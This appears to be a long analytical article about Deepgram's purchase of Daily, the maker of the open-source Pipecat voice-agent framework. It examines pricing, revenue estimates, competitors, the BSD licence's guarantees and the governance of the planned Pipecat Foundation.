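Pipecat's November release, version 1.16.0, includes part of the standard. Its package page describes an example in which the language model writes tags for emotions and for sounds such as laughter, and the text-to-speech model performs them. The tags "follow the Real-time Context Standard", and Pipecat provides examples for ten of the 32 text-to-speech providers it supports.

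This is the guidance on how a reply should sound, which LiveKit also offers. The page gives no example of flagging a whisper or an unclear word to the language model. That would be the more original half of RCS, and the cake order depends on it.

As of early December 2026, Pipecat is the only visible user of RCS. The ten examples don't show that ten companies have adopted the standard, because Pipecat's developers can write such examples without the suppliers' help.

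Web searches also don't turn up a specification, although one may exist in Pipecat's documentation or code repository. It is unclear who may change the standard, or whether the planned Pipecat Foundation will have a say. RCS is open in the practical sense that other developers can study and copy Pipecat's code. But a competitor who copies the current tags can't tell from the code which are a settled part of the standard and which might change in the next release.

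Pipecat handled this better with an earlier standard, which covers messages between an app and the server that runs its agent. Pipecat's *The RTVI Standard* (2025) gives a version number and a release date, so a developer can build for version 1.0 and know what it includes.

Formal standards bodies go further. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a format for describing emotions, *Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0* (Baggia, Pelachaud and colleagues, 2014). It was designed both for recognising users' emotions and for generating a system's own emotional behaviour, which is close to what RCS is meant to do. The consortium named the editors, took public comments, published its responses and listed working implementations, but text-to-speech companies still use incompatible tags twelve years later.

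So a careful public process doesn't ensure that anyone will use the result. RCS has one advantage in gaining adoption, which is that Pipecat can supply the adapters itself, so its users can benefit before any text-to-speech company changes its product. Getting other frameworks to adopt RCS will be harder. LiveKit, for example, already has its own tags and would be adopting a format designed by a direct competitor.

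Also, no public test shows that RCS makes conversations better. LiveKit cites a 2025 study in the *Journal of Business Research* that found customers were less satisfied, and less likely to buy again, when a voice agent handled their problem. This finding is a reason to improve voice agents, but it doesn't show that emotion tags would help.

Other voice companies do publish tests of their own products. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) reports that about 75 per cent of listeners preferred ElevenLabs' new voice model to competing ones in blind comparisons. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) reports that, on 1,785 recorded questions, the timing of its model's replies overlapped with the human speaker's 89 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the next closest system. Companies choose tests that make their products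 look good, and neither of these measures whether an agent understood the customer. To test RCS, Deepgram could run the same calls with and without the metadata, then count the wrong bookings and unnecessary questions and measure any extra delay.

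## Why would a speech-model company buy the maker of a free framework?

Pipecat's licence already allowed Deepgram to build a commercial product on the code, and Deepgram could have hired engineers to improve it. Buying Daily therefore has to bring other benefits. Pipecat's users might buy Deepgram's speech models, Daily's network and hosting bring in their own revenue, and Daily's engineers know things that Deepgram's may not.

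### How Deepgram makes money

Deepgram charges developers for each second of audio it transcribes and each thousand characters of text it turns into speech. They can pay as they go or buy at least $4,000 of prepaid credit a year, which lowers the rates by up to 20 per cent. Large customers negotiate their own prices, and some run Deepgram's models on their own hardware.

With this kind of pricing, Deepgram's revenue grows as its customers' products get more use. A restaurant chain whose agent answers twice as many calls pays about twice as much for transcription, even if Deepgram's sales staff never contact it again.

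A free framework can increase this usage because every agent built with it needs models. The first step in Deepgram's guide to Pipecat is to open a Deepgram account, which comes with $200 of free credit. That buys almost 700 hours of transcription at current prices, plenty for building and testing an agent. Deepgram starts to earn money when the agent goes into service and uses up the credit.

Hosting gives Deepgram a second way to make money. If a developer runs an agent on Pipecat Cloud with a competitor's models, Deepgram will lose the model revenue but still collect the hosting fee.

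### An hour of transcription and an hour of conversation

Deepgram also sells the Voice Agent API, a single service that covers the whole conversation. The developer's software sends and receives audio over a WebSocket. Deepgram runs the speech-to-text, language and text-to-speech models, decides when the caller has finished speaking and handles interruptions. The developer supplies the instructions and any tools, such as access to the restaurant's booking system.

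The research firm Sacra puts live transcription with Deepgram's Nova-3 model at $0.0077 a minute and the Voice Agent API at $4.50 an hour. Deepgram's *Pricing* confirms the second figure, but the first is out of date. In late November 2026 the pay-as-you-go rates were as follows:

| Service | Per minute | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Live transcription, Nova-3, one language | $0.0048 | $0.29 |
| Live transcription, Flux, English | $0.0065 | $0.39 |
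| Voice Agent API, standard | $0.075 | $4.50 |
| The same, with the developer's own language model | $0.065 | $3.90 |
| The same, with the developer's own text-to-speech | $0.056 | $3.36 |
| The same, with both | $0.050 | $3.00 |
| Voice Agent API, advanced | $0.163 | $9.78 |

An hour of the standard Voice Agent API therefore costs nearly 16 times as much as an hour of Nova-3 transcription. The $4.21 difference has to cover Deepgram's costs for the language model, the text-to-speech and the servers that coordinate them, so it isn't all profit.

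The discounts give a rough idea of what the $4.50 pays for. A developer who supplies their own language model and text-to-speech still pays $3.00 an hour. Transcription accounts for 39 cents of that at the list price of Flux, the model the Voice Agent API uses. The other $2.61, more than half the full price, covers running the conversation and any profit Deepgram makes.

Pipecat's code does much of the same work for free. Suppose the restaurant runs Pipecat on its own servers, with Flux for transcription and Deepgram's Aura-2 model for the voice. If the agent speaks for half of each hour at 150 words a minute, and a word takes up six characters including the space, the agent speaks 27,000 characters an hour. At three cents per thousand characters, Aura-2 costs 81 cents an hour, and Flux brings Deepgram's total to $1.20. Deepgram would get $3.90 an hour if the restaurant used the Voice Agent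 API instead and still supplied its own language model.

The restaurant wouldn't save the whole $2.70, since it would need servers and someone to maintain them. But a company with a lot of calls could save a substantial amount, so Pipecat was already a cheaper alternative to one of Deepgram's own products. It will remain one after the acquisition, but Deepgram will be able to offer developers who use Pipecat hosting as well as models.

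It is unclear how much Deepgram will charge for the combination. The November price list had no entry for the new Voice Agent Platform, which could cost about as much as the Voice Agent API or much less.

### How big is Deepgram?

Deepgram is private, so outsiders have to estimate its revenue. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue projected over a full year) was $28m at the end of 2024, $60m at the end of 2025 and $100m in August 2026. On these estimates, revenue more than doubled in 2025 and kept growing at the same pace in 2026.

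Deepgram's customer counts are harder to make sense of. In January, it wrote that more than 1,300 organisations "build Voice AI functionality powered by Deepgram APIs". In October, Dina reported the company's figure as more than 5,000 organisations running its speech models in production. Deepgram doesn't seem to have explained the difference.

Growth alone is an unlikely explanation. The number of customers would have had to almost quadruple in less than ten months, while Sacra's revenue estimate rose by two-thirds between December and August. Average revenue per customer would have fallen from about $46,000 a year to about $20,000. This could happen if thousands of small companies signed up, but Deepgram more likely counted different things.

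The January announcement also introduced a "Powered by Deepgram" label, so the 1,300 may have been companies that build Deepgram's models into their own products. The 5,000 could then include every business that uses the models at all, even just to transcribe its own calls. This is a guess, and the wording doesn't entirely support it, because "in production" sounds like the stricter test. SiliconANGLE added to the confusion by calling the 1,300 "enterprise clients", a description that Deepgram's announcement didn't use. In any case, the two numbers are not good evidence of fourfold growth.

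Deepgram's *One Voice Agent API for the whole conversation* gives a third count, for the Voice Agent API alone, of more than 1,000 organisations and 47 million minutes of conversation. The page doesn't state the period for the minutes, but the most natural reading is that they are the total since the product's launch, which Deepgram announced in June 2025. At the standard list price, those minutes would have brought in about $3.5m in total, which is very little for a company with $100m in annualised revenue.

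If that reading is right, Deepgram's bundled service had many users but not much traffic when the company decided to buy Daily. Most of Deepgram's revenue must still have come from selling models, including to developers who ran their voice agents on someone else's framework.

### The falling price of transcription

On the day of the announcement, Hermes Frangoudis, director of developer relations at Agora, wrote on X that selling only speech-to-text "was not viable long term". Frangoudis pointed out that AssemblyAI, which began with speech-to-text, was releasing text-to-speech, and that Rime had models that take in speech and answer in speech. Like Daily, Agora sells infrastructure for live audio and video, so it benefits if customers believe models alone aren't enough.

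Mehta quoted the post but disagreed slightly, because Deepgram had already released a text-to-speech model, though nobody outside the company knew how popular it was. Deepgram had also been selling the Voice Agent API for more than a year, so it was not "strictly" a speech-to-text provider. Frangoudis's point works better as an explanation of why Deepgram had been adding products long before it bought Daily.

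Deepgram's prices support Frangoudis's account of the underlying problem. The current Nova-3 rate is 38 per cent below the one in Sacra's profile, although Deepgram labels its speech-to-text prices as promotional and may raise them again. It charges 29 cents an hour for Nova-3, compared with 35 cents for Nova-2 and 99 cents for Enhanced, which are both older models.

Sacra's estimates imply a similar fall in earlier years. Usage of Deepgram's services grew 3.3-fold in 2024, while revenue grew a little more than twofold, so revenue per unit of usage fell by about a third. Some of the fall may reflect discounts for customers who had grown large. Deepgram could still do well despite this, since Sacra estimates that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) was above 85 per cent in 2024. But the company had to handle far more audio each year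 to double its revenue.

Competitors make it hard for a speech-model company to raise prices. Speko's *The Router for Voice AI* compares speech-to-text models by price and by word error rate, the number of mistakes per hundred words. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro has an error rate of 2.0 per cent and costs $0.0075 a minute. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini Transcribe has a rate of 2.7 per cent and costs $0.0030, and Inworld's model has a rate of 3.3 per cent and costs $0.0025. Speko sells a service that picks a model for each conversation, so it has an interest in showing that no supplier is best at everything. Speko also measured the errors on recordings, and models often do worse on live speech.

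Deepgram has long advertised itself as two to five times cheaper than its competitors, but by Speko's figures that is no longer true of Nova-3. At $0.0048 a minute, it costs about two-thirds as much as AssemblyAI's model and considerably more than the cheaper models from OpenAI and Inworld. Developers can also run Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech-to-text model, and pay only for the hardware. The first threat to Deepgram that Sacra lists is that speech recognition could become a commodity, a product customers choose mainly on price.

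### Is Deepgram becoming an infrastructure company?

Voice companies have usually grown by making a good model and then either letting developers discover it or hiring a large sales force, as ElevenLabs did. Mehta sees Deepgram as trying instead to own a layer of infrastructure that other companies build on. Until now, it was one of several suppliers a developer might choose for a voice agent. With Daily, it can also supply the framework, the hosting and the network that carries the audio.

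Daily's network fills a gap for Deepgram. Deepgram's Voice Agent API works over a WebSocket, which suits phone calls because their audio travels between servers. A company with a browser or mobile app needs another way to get audio from its users over an unreliable connection, and Daily has sold one for years.

Mehta also expects Deepgram to learn quickly from developers where its models and infrastructure fall short, if the Pipecat community stays healthy. For example, if developers kept finding that Flux mishears times of day over bad phone lines, Deepgram's engineers could hear about it from colleagues who work on Pipecat every day, instead of waiting for a customer to complain or leave. This is a modest gain, though, because they could already read public discussions of Pipecat's problems.

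Mehta also notes that Daily's technology can carry video and other data, which would give Deepgram a role in products that don't use its speech models. In posts on X, Kramer described the broader aim of a standard toolkit for "all software that has a human in the loop". Kramer also quoted a partner who calls Pipecat "Linux for real-time AI", after the free operating system that runs on most servers.

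Deepgram's chief executive, Stephenson, gave a more technical reason in the company's announcement, saying the acquisition would let Deepgram "tackle the whole voice system" and help developers get from a prototype to a working product faster. Stephenson had made a similar argument in January. When SiliconANGLE asked about restaurant chains that had cut back their voice-ordering trials, including Taco Bell and McDonald's, Stephenson blamed the difficulty of "getting both the model layer and infrastructure layer right".

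When a caller waits too long for a reply, the delay may come from the transcription, the language model or the network. A company that runs all three can look for the cause without asking three suppliers. Deepgram had already tried this approach on a smaller scale when it bought OfOne, a drive-through ordering company.

But companies don't have to merge to make their products work well together. Deepgram and the Pipecat team developed the Real-Time Context Standard while they were separate companies, and Pipecat became popular by connecting models from dozens of suppliers. Ownership probably speeds up the work, because one management can set priorities for both teams. It also gives Deepgram the hosting revenue, which Daily would have kept if the companies had only cooperated.

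### LiveKit and the large AI companies

LiveKit already had most of what Deepgram is putting together. Besides its framework and network, it runs LiveKit Inference, a service that lets developers use other companies' models. The Datatech Times' *Speechmatics and LiveKit integrate to close voice agent accuracy gap* (2026) reports that developers can switch speech providers there in under a minute. They don't need a separate API key (the code that identifies a customer to a supplier) for each provider.

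This is convenient for developers but uncomfortable for the companies that make the models. A developer who uses Speechmatics through LiveKit needs no direct relationship with Speechmatics and can easily replace it. Deepgram is in the same position, since it reaches some of its customers through LiveKit. If most developers chose their models inside LiveKit's service, LiveKit would have considerable power over what Deepgram could charge. Owning a rival framework gives Deepgram another route to developers.

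The acquisition could damage the existing route, however. Deepgram now competes with LiveKit in frameworks, networks and hosting while also supplying it, so LiveKit might prefer to promote Speechmatics or AssemblyAI. Vapi, another Deepgram customer, sells its own platform for building voice agents and may not welcome a similar one from the company that transcribes its calls. Deepgram could lose revenue even if both customers stay, because each can shift some of its traffic to another supplier.

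Large technology companies compete with Deepgram in two ways. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell speech recognition as part of their cloud services. Sacra warns that these companies can afford to charge low prices and bundle speech recognition with products their customers already buy. OpenAI and Google also sell speech-to-speech models, which are a bigger threat because they replace all three models in a cascaded system. A restaurant that switches to one may no longer need Flux or Aura-2.

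Daily gives Deepgram some protection against speech-to-speech models. A Pipecat agent that uses one still needs somewhere to run and a way to exchange audio with the customer, so Deepgram could earn something from a conversation in which OpenAI supplied the only model. The protection is only partial, because OpenAI runs its own WebRTC network, and a framework has less to do when a model listens and speaks continuously.

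### Other acquisitions in 2026

Frangoudis called the Deepgram deal part of a consolidation in voice AI. Several other companies in the field made acquisitions in 2026, though they didn't all buy the same kind of thing.

On 2 October, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Seattle voice AI startup Ultravox, formerly known as Fixie, acquired by Inworld* that Inworld, whose speech models compete with Deepgram's, had bought Ultravox. Ultravox had raised $17m to build speech models that handle turn-taking and interruptions. Like Deepgram, Inworld didn't disclose the price. Both companies wanted to improve live conversation, but Inworld bought another model-maker, whereas Deepgram bought the software and network around the models.

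DeepL's purchase of Mixhalo in June is a closer parallel. DeepL makes translation software, and Mixhalo has a platform for sending live audio with very little delay. According to Telecompaper's *DeepL acquires Mixhalo; establishes San Francisco office*, DeepL plans to use the platform to offer spoken translation at conferences and other large events. Spoken translation is of little use to an audience if it lags far behind the speaker, so DeepL had much the same reason as Deepgram to want to control delivery as well as the model.

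The trend extends to finished applications. Superhuman, which makes productivity software, bought the meeting notetaker Fathom in September, and Mehta expects more such deals as dictation, notetaking and assistant apps add one another's features.

Most of these buyers were adding something they lacked, so the deals don't yet leave developers with many fewer suppliers. They suggest that other companies shared Deepgram's view that a good speech model isn't enough on its own. Unlike the other deals, Deepgram's purchase included a framework that its competitors also use, and Deepgram has promised to let them keep using it.

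### Pipecat's users don't have to buy anything

That promise is also the deal's main commercial weakness. Sacra says keeping Pipecat open could attract more developers, but using it "does not guarantee spending" on Deepgram's models or infrastructure. A restaurant can build its agent with Pipecat, transcribe calls with AssemblyAI, use a voice from ElevenLabs and run everything on its own servers. Deepgram would then be paying some of the engineers who maintain the restaurant's software while earning nothing from the restaurant.

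Competitors can recruit customers through Pipecat as easily as Deepgram can. AssemblyAI has a page promoting its transcription to Pipecat developers, and if Deepgram's investment makes the framework more popular, AssemblyAI will benefit without sharing the cost. Deepgram could try to prevent this by making the framework favor its own models, but it would risk driving away the developers it bought Daily to reach.

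Even developers who choose Deepgram each bring in little money. At the $1.20 an hour worked out above, Deepgram would need more than eight million hours of conversation to add $10m to its annual revenue, a tenth of what Sacra estimates it was making in August. With transcription alone, at 39 cents an hour, it would need almost 26 million hours. Deepgram reports 47 million minutes for the Voice Agent API, which is less than 0.8 million hours.

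Those numbers look less daunting if voice agents spread as quickly as Deepgram expects. Stephenson told Mehta that most AI use today involves waiting seconds or minutes for a result, and that almost all of it will move to real time. The deal could also pay off with fewer hours if many developers choose Pipecat Cloud, because Deepgram would earn money from hosting, whichever models they used. A developer who self-hosts Pipecat and buys models elsewhere brings Deepgram little direct revenue, but may still report bugs, write integrations and introduce the framework to a future employer that pays.

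## What does Pipecat's licence guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The BSD 2-Clause licence protects the versions of Pipecat that developers already have, but it wouldn't stop Deepgram from putting new versions under stricter terms. Deepgram might do that if it decided it was paying for a framework that mostly benefits other companies. Developers' only protection against this is Deepgram's promise and whatever powers the planned foundation turns out to have.

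### The terms of the licence

Pipecat's licence, published by the Open Source Initiative as *The 2-Clause BSD License*, lets anyone use and redistribute the software, "with or without modification", on two conditions. Copies of the source code must keep the copyright notice, the conditions and a disclaimer. Copies in binary form, which computers can run but people can't easily read, must include the same text in the documentation or other accompanying material.

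Both conditions apply only to redistribution. A restaurant that runs a Pipecat agent on its own servers isn't giving anyone a copy, so it doesn't have to meet either condition. If it sold the agent to other restaurants as software to install, it would have to include the notice, but it could charge any price and keep its changes secret.

One developer has already used this freedom to rewrite Pipecat in the programming language Go. The result, jargo (2026), works without Daily's network. It keeps Daily's copyright notice word for word, as the licence requires, and includes a statement that Daily has no connection with the project.

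The disclaimer protects the people who wrote the code. They provide it "as is" (GNU's *License:BSD-2-Clause*), without any warranty that it works. If a bug in Pipecat books 200 callers for the wrong evening, the restaurant can't expect Daily or an outside contributor to cover the loss. A company that wants someone to be responsible for faults has to negotiate a separate contract.

### Comparison with the GPL and Apache 2.0

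Some open-source licences are stricter, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the GPL too. If Pipecat used the GPL, a competitor couldn't sell a closed product based on the code. Neither could Deepgram, unless it owned all the code or got permission from the other owners. The restaurant would hardly be affected, because running software on its own server doesn't count as distributing it.

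Like Pipecat's licence, Apache 2.0 allows closed products, but it also covers patents. A patent on a method, such as a way of detecting that a caller has finished speaking, can apply even to entirely new code. Under Apache 2.0, contributors expressly license any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that patent licence.

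The BSD text doesn't mention patents. The summary in *BSD 2-Clause License* lists commercial use, modification, distribution and private use as permissions, but not patent use. If a contributor brought a patent claim against a Pipecat user, the user could argue that permission to use the code implies permission to use the patent. The argument is reasonable, but most companies would rather have the permission in writing.

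### Why released versions stay usable

The licence applies to each copy of the code that Daily has released under it. If Deepgram changed the terms for a future version 2.0, developers with copies of version 1.16.0 could keep using and sharing them under the old terms.

The BSD licence has no end date and no clause that lets the copyright holder withdraw permission. But unlike Apache 2.0, it isn't explicitly irrevocable, and lawyers have debated whether a copyright holder could cancel a licence granted for free. An attempt would probably fail against companies that had built products relying on the licence.

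A more practical risk is that old versions become hard to find. Whoever controls the official repository, which holds the code and its history, could delete it, along with the packages that developers download. Other people's copies would still be legal, and Ecosyste.ms counted 1,885 forks of Pipecat on the code-hosting site GitHub in April 2026. GitHub calls any copy a user makes on the site a fork, and most of these were probably made only to propose a change, not to develop a separate version. A company that depends on Pipecat should keep its own copy, including the libraries Pipecat needs.

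### How could Deepgram close a later version?

Deepgram could release a closed version 2.0 of Pipecat, containing code by Daily's staff, code by outside contributors and new code. Deepgram will control Daily's copyright after the acquisition, unless Daily transfers it to the foundation, and a copyright holder can offer its own work on any terms. The BSD licence already lets Deepgram use the outside contributors' code in a closed product if it keeps the required notices. Deepgram can also choose the terms for any new code its engineers write.

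The new terms would restrict only the new code. If nine-tenths of version 2.0 had already appeared in 1.16.0, anyone could still take that part from the older version. They couldn't copy the remaining tenth, so if it included a security fix, they would have to write their own.

Deepgram could also leave Pipecat's licence alone and put its best new features only in its commercial Voice Agent Platform. In October it promised to keep "all of Pipecat" open source and vendor neutral, but those features might never count as part of Pipecat. Developers would find this harder to object to than a change of licence, and a fork wouldn't give them the features.

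### Who owns outside contributions?

Pipecat's source code carries the line "Copyright (c) 2024-2026, Daily". But almost 400 people have contributed to the project, and that line alone doesn't make Daily the owner of their work. Copyright normally belongs to whoever wrote the code, or to their employer, and in the United States transferring it requires a signed document.

Some projects therefore ask contributors to sign an agreement that either transfers the copyright or only gives the project permission to use the work. The agreement described in Google's *How to contribute* only gives permission, so contributors keep their copyright. LiveKit also requires contributors to its agent framework to sign an agreement.

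Pipecat may not have a contributor agreement. Ecosyste.ms's April record of the repository includes a contribution guide but no file for a contributor agreement or a sign-off rule, under which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. This isn't conclusive, because a project can keep its agreement elsewhere and collect signatures through a bot.

If contributors sign nothing, GitHub's default rule is that they keep their copyright and license their work on the same terms as the rest of Pipecat. If Pipecat were under the GPL, Deepgram would find it difficult to make Pipecat closed-source, because it would have to get permission from hundreds of people or rewrite their code.

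Under the BSD licence, it makes little difference who owns the copyright in a piece of Pipecat's code. Suppose an engineer at AssemblyAI wrote part of Pipecat's connection to AssemblyAI's models. The engineer couldn't stop Deepgram from selling that code in a closed product, but could insist that Deepgram keep the copyright notice and could give the same code to a fork.

Every other company has the same right. LiveKit, for example, could copy Pipecat's code for handling interruptions into its own framework. So although Deepgram owns Daily's copyright, it can legally do little with the existing code that its competitors can't. Its main advantages are Pipecat's name, the paying customers and the engineers who know the code best.

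### What the licence doesn't cover

The BSD licence gives no right to use the Pipecat name, which is a matter for trademark law. The makers of a fork would therefore be wise to choose a new name, whether Deepgram or the foundation ends up owning the old one.

Paid hosting is also separate from the licence. This includes Pipecat Cloud deployed in the customer's own environment, which Pipecat's home page calls Pipecat Enterprise. Customers of these services depend on their contracts, and Deepgram could drop a service when those contracts end.

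The code that connects Pipecat to Daily's network has the same BSD licence as the rest of the framework. Developers may copy and change it, but they need a Daily account to use it because it relies on Daily's own Python software kit and servers. Similarly, Pipecat includes free code for calling Deepgram's models, but Deepgram decides what they cost and when to retire them.

The licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep working on Pipecat. The maintainers write that they "aim to review all contributions promptly", but they aren't obliged to. Pipecat's support page directs free users to the project's Discord chat and GitHub, while companies that want to work directly with senior engineers can pay for enterprise support.

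Deepgram could keep its promise about the licence and still move most of Pipecat's engineers to other work. The code would remain free, but its connections to other companies' models would gradually stop working as those companies changed their services. Developers might not notice for months, though they would notice a change of licence immediately.

### A phone agent after a change of licence

Suppose a restaurant chain runs its phone agent on Pipecat 1.16.0, using AssemblyAI for transcription and ElevenLabs for the voice. Suppose Deepgram then breaks its promise and releases a closed version 2.0 that works only with Deepgram's models.

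The chain can keep running 1.16.0 for as long as it likes, without paying for the code or asking permission. It can also change the code, hire a contractor to maintain it, or publish a fork with other companies. It first needs to make sure its software installs exactly 1.16.0, because a routine update might otherwise install version 2.0.

After that, the chain has to arrange its own maintenance. If ElevenLabs replaced the interface that 1.16.0 uses, the agent would be unable to speak until someone updated the connector. Someone would also have to watch for security holes in Pipecat and in the libraries it uses.

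Pipecat 1.16.0 runs on Python 3.11 to 3.14 but not on 3.15, because one of the libraries it needs wasn't ready for that version. Python's developers plan to stop issuing security fixes for 3.14 in October 2030, so the chain would also need to adapt its copy of Pipecat to a newer version of Python by then.

All this might take a quarter of one engineer's time, since the chain needs connectors for only one phone provider and three models. At $200,000 a year per engineer, that would cost $50,000 a year. Maintaining a fork for everyone would cost much more, because Pipecat has more than 200 integrations. Daily needed 18 engineers to build the framework, and the same number working full-time on a fork would cost $3.6m a year.

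A smaller team could run a fork with fewer integrations. jargo supported 12 text-to-speech providers in July 2026, while Pipecat now supports 32. Deepgram's competitors would also have good reason to share the cost of a fork, since Pipecat brings them customers, but they would first have to agree on who was in charge.

### Leaving Daily's network as well

The chain's calls may never pass through Daily's network, since Twilio can send them directly to the agent over a WebSocket. But the chain may use Daily for telephony and recording, which Pipecat's *DailyTransport* lists among the platform's features, and it may also rent hosting on Pipecat Cloud. Closing the framework wouldn't automatically end those services, though the chain might still want to leave to avoid depending on a company that had just broken a promise.

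| What the chain gets from Daily | Possible replacement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone connection | Twilio, Telnyx, Plivo or Exotel | Changing the transport, moving the phone number and testing calls |
| Call recording | A recorder in the pipeline | Storage, and code to manage the recordings |
| Pipecat Cloud | The chain's own servers or another host | Enough servers for the busiest hour, and staff to look after them |
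| Krisp's noise reduction | A licence from Krisp, or the free RNNoise | Krisp's fee, or more background voices in the audio |

If the move took two engineers a month, it would cost about $33,000 at the salary assumed above. The effect on running costs is harder to predict, because the chain would replace Daily's bill with bills from a phone provider and perhaps a hosting company. Customers shouldn't notice the change if the chain can keep its phone number.

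Leaving would be harder if the chain also had a mobile app built with React Native, a common toolkit for making iPhone and Android apps from the same code. Pipecat offers only two transports for such apps. One uses Daily's network, and the other is SmallWebRTC, the direct connection, which Pipecat recommends in such apps "for local development and demos". If SmallWebRTC proved too unreliable for real customers, the chain would have to write its own transport for another network or rebuild part of the app.

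## Who will control Pipecat under the new foundation?

The Pipecat Foundation should give companies other than Deepgram a say in the framework's future. Dina reported, citing Kramer's post, that a steering committee will manage it and that companies that compete with Deepgram will have seats. Little else about the foundation is public. Pipecat's main developers are about to become Deepgram employees, which may give Deepgram more influence than seats on the committee would.

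### Members, money and legal form

As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have published the foundation's member list. In the post that Mehta reproduced, Backman described the members only as "leading AI companies, including many who compete with Deepgram". Pipecat's home page names six companies that build with it: NVIDIA, Anthropic, Cresta, AWS, Mercor and ServiceNow. Any of them might have joined, but using Pipecat doesn't make a company a member. NVIDIA and AWS would count as competitors because they sell speech models. ServiceNow would be a less convincing check on Deepgram, because it or its venture arm invested in Deepgram in January.

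Membership may also give a company little say over Pipecat. Backman was talking about the foundation's members and Kramer about its steering committee, and a company could join the foundation without getting a vote on the committee. Deepgram could control the committee even if several competitors had seats on it. For example, if AssemblyAI, ElevenLabs, Cartesia and NVIDIA each held one of nine seats and Deepgram's staff held the other five, Deepgram could win every vote.

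It is unclear whether the foundation exists as a legal body. A registered non-profit can own a trademark, hold money and sign contracts in its own name, but a committee that Deepgram and Daily set up between themselves can't, and Deepgram could overrule or dissolve it. Backman's "We've formed" could describe either. The foundation could also operate inside a larger organisation, such as the Linux Foundation, which holds assets for many open-source projects.

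It is also unclear who will pay for the foundation or appoint the committee. Deepgram promised to invest in Pipecat's development and community, which could mean a grant to the foundation or just the salaries of Daily's engineers. If Deepgram picks the first committee, and each committee picks the next, Deepgram's early influence could last for years.

Kramer wrote on X that Deepgram "is committed to the plan around the Pipecat Foundation". That suggests some of these questions were still open on 29 October.

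### The name, the code and the package account

An independent foundation needs to hold the Pipecat name, the GitHub repository and the account that publishes the package, because these determine which copy of the code is official.

The repository used to be in Daily's GitHub account, under names such as "dailyai". By April 2026 it was in a separate account called pipecat-ai, according to Ecosyste.ms. This makes a handover easier, because Daily could give the foundation the whole account without moving any code. But you can't tell from the account's name who administers it. In late November, neither Pipecat's home page nor the GitHub description reproduced on Trendshift's *pipecat-ai/pipecat* (2026) mentioned the foundation.

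Ecosyste.ms's April record also shows no governance file, no list of maintainers and no code-owners file, which names the people who must approve changes to particular parts of a project. Daily may have had clear internal rules, but it didn't publish them in the repository, so the foundation will probably have to write its rules from scratch.

Most developers install Pipecat from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The account that holds it has eight packages, including one for the commercial Pipecat Cloud. Someone will have to separate that package from the open-source framework if the foundation is to be independent. Otherwise, either the foundation will take over the account and control part of a Deepgram product, or Deepgram will keep it and control how the free framework reaches its users.

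Control of the repository and control of the package are also closely linked. Pipecat's developers published version 1.16.0 through Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts files from an automated process on GitHub that the package's owners have approved. Anyone who controls that process can release an official update. A foundation that owned the name but not the repository could object to a release or sue over the trademark, but it couldn't block the release.

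Control of the Pipecat name still matters, because the licence lets a fork copy everything else. Trademark registers are public, so if Daily has registered the name, developers can check whether the trademark is transferred to the foundation. A transfer would be better evidence of the foundation's independence than another statement from Daily or Deepgram.

### Who writes Pipecat?

Kramer said that Pipecat had almost 400 contributors and that 18 engineers built it. The 18 are probably Daily's own engineers, since Kramer was describing what Daily had made. It is unclear from Dina's paraphrase whether they include everyone at Daily who ever worked on the framework or only the current team. Either way, 18 out of 400, or about 5 per cent, doesn't measure how much of Pipecat Daily is responsible for.

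Kramer's figure of 400 contributors is also uncertain, since Trendshift counted 263 in late November. Kramer may have included people who worked on Pipecat's other repositories, such as the software kits for phone apps, but neither figure comes with a definition of "contributor".

Pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, show how contributors divide the work better than the number of contributors does. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pipecat-ai / pipecat issue stats*, with data from 2025, counts 1,407 pull requests by 199 people. Two of them, with the usernames aconchillo and markbackman, opened 714, or 51 per cent. The 15 most active people opened 79 per cent. The other 184 opened an average of 1.6 each, which is typical of users who fix a single bug that affects them and then stop contributing.

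The username markbackman belongs to Backman, who announced the foundation on X and who led product at Daily, according to AI Engineer's *Mark Backman*. Kramer opened another 55 pull requests. Chad Bailey, whom AI Engineer's *Chad Bailey* lists as a Daily solutions engineer, opened 46. Together, the three opened 31 per cent of the pull requests. Daily's true share must be higher, because this figure leaves out their colleagues.

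Pull requests are a crude measure, since one may correct a typo and another may rewrite how Pipecat handles interruptions. But a later measure also points to a small core of contributors. RepoPilot's *pipecat-ai/pipecat* (2026), an automated analysis from May, found six active contributors, one of whom had made 57 per cent of recent commits (saved changes to the code). RepoPilot rated the project "Healthy across the board", and its only warning was about this concentration.

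### Why employment matters

If the steering committee votes that Pipecat should support a new feature from ElevenLabs, somebody has to write the code, and a maintainer has to review it and add it to the next release. If those people work for Deepgram, their managers decide what they work on and whether they get a raise. The committee can't ensure the work gets done unless Deepgram has agreed to let it direct their time, or the committee has money to hire its own developers.

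ElevenLabs could write the code itself, as many suppliers presumably do. It would still need a maintainer to approve the change.

Deepgram could benefit even if Pipecat's maintainers try hard to be fair. A Pipecat developer who has a problem with Deepgram's Flux will be able to ask the person who built it, but might wait days for an answer from AssemblyAI. Suppliers normally show partners new models before release so that support is ready on launch day, but AssemblyAI may not want to show an unreleased model to a competitor's employees. Pipecat would then support Deepgram's new models sooner than AssemblyAI's.

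Daily also had a conflict of interest, though a narrower one. It sold a network, so it had a reason to favour its own transport over LiveKit's. But it had little reason to care whether Pipecat users chose Deepgram's speech models or AssemblyAI's, since it sold none of its own.

The developers have some influence over their new employer. Kramer called keeping Pipecat open "fundamental to our decision to join Deepgram", and if Deepgram broke its promise to do so, Kramer and others could leave. They would be hard to replace because they know the code better than anyone. But this protection depends on a handful of people, some of whom may leave for reasons unrelated to Pipecat.

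### How to favour one vendor without changing the licence

Defaults are the least visible way to control the framework. Pipecat can collect a language model's output into whole sentences before sending them to a text-to-speech service. Cartesia's servers also hold text back by default, for up to three seconds, in case more is coming. Together, these delays could make a customer wait a long time for the agent to speak. In version 1.2.0, from May 2026, Pipecat set Cartesia's delay to zero whenever Pipecat was already collecting sentences.

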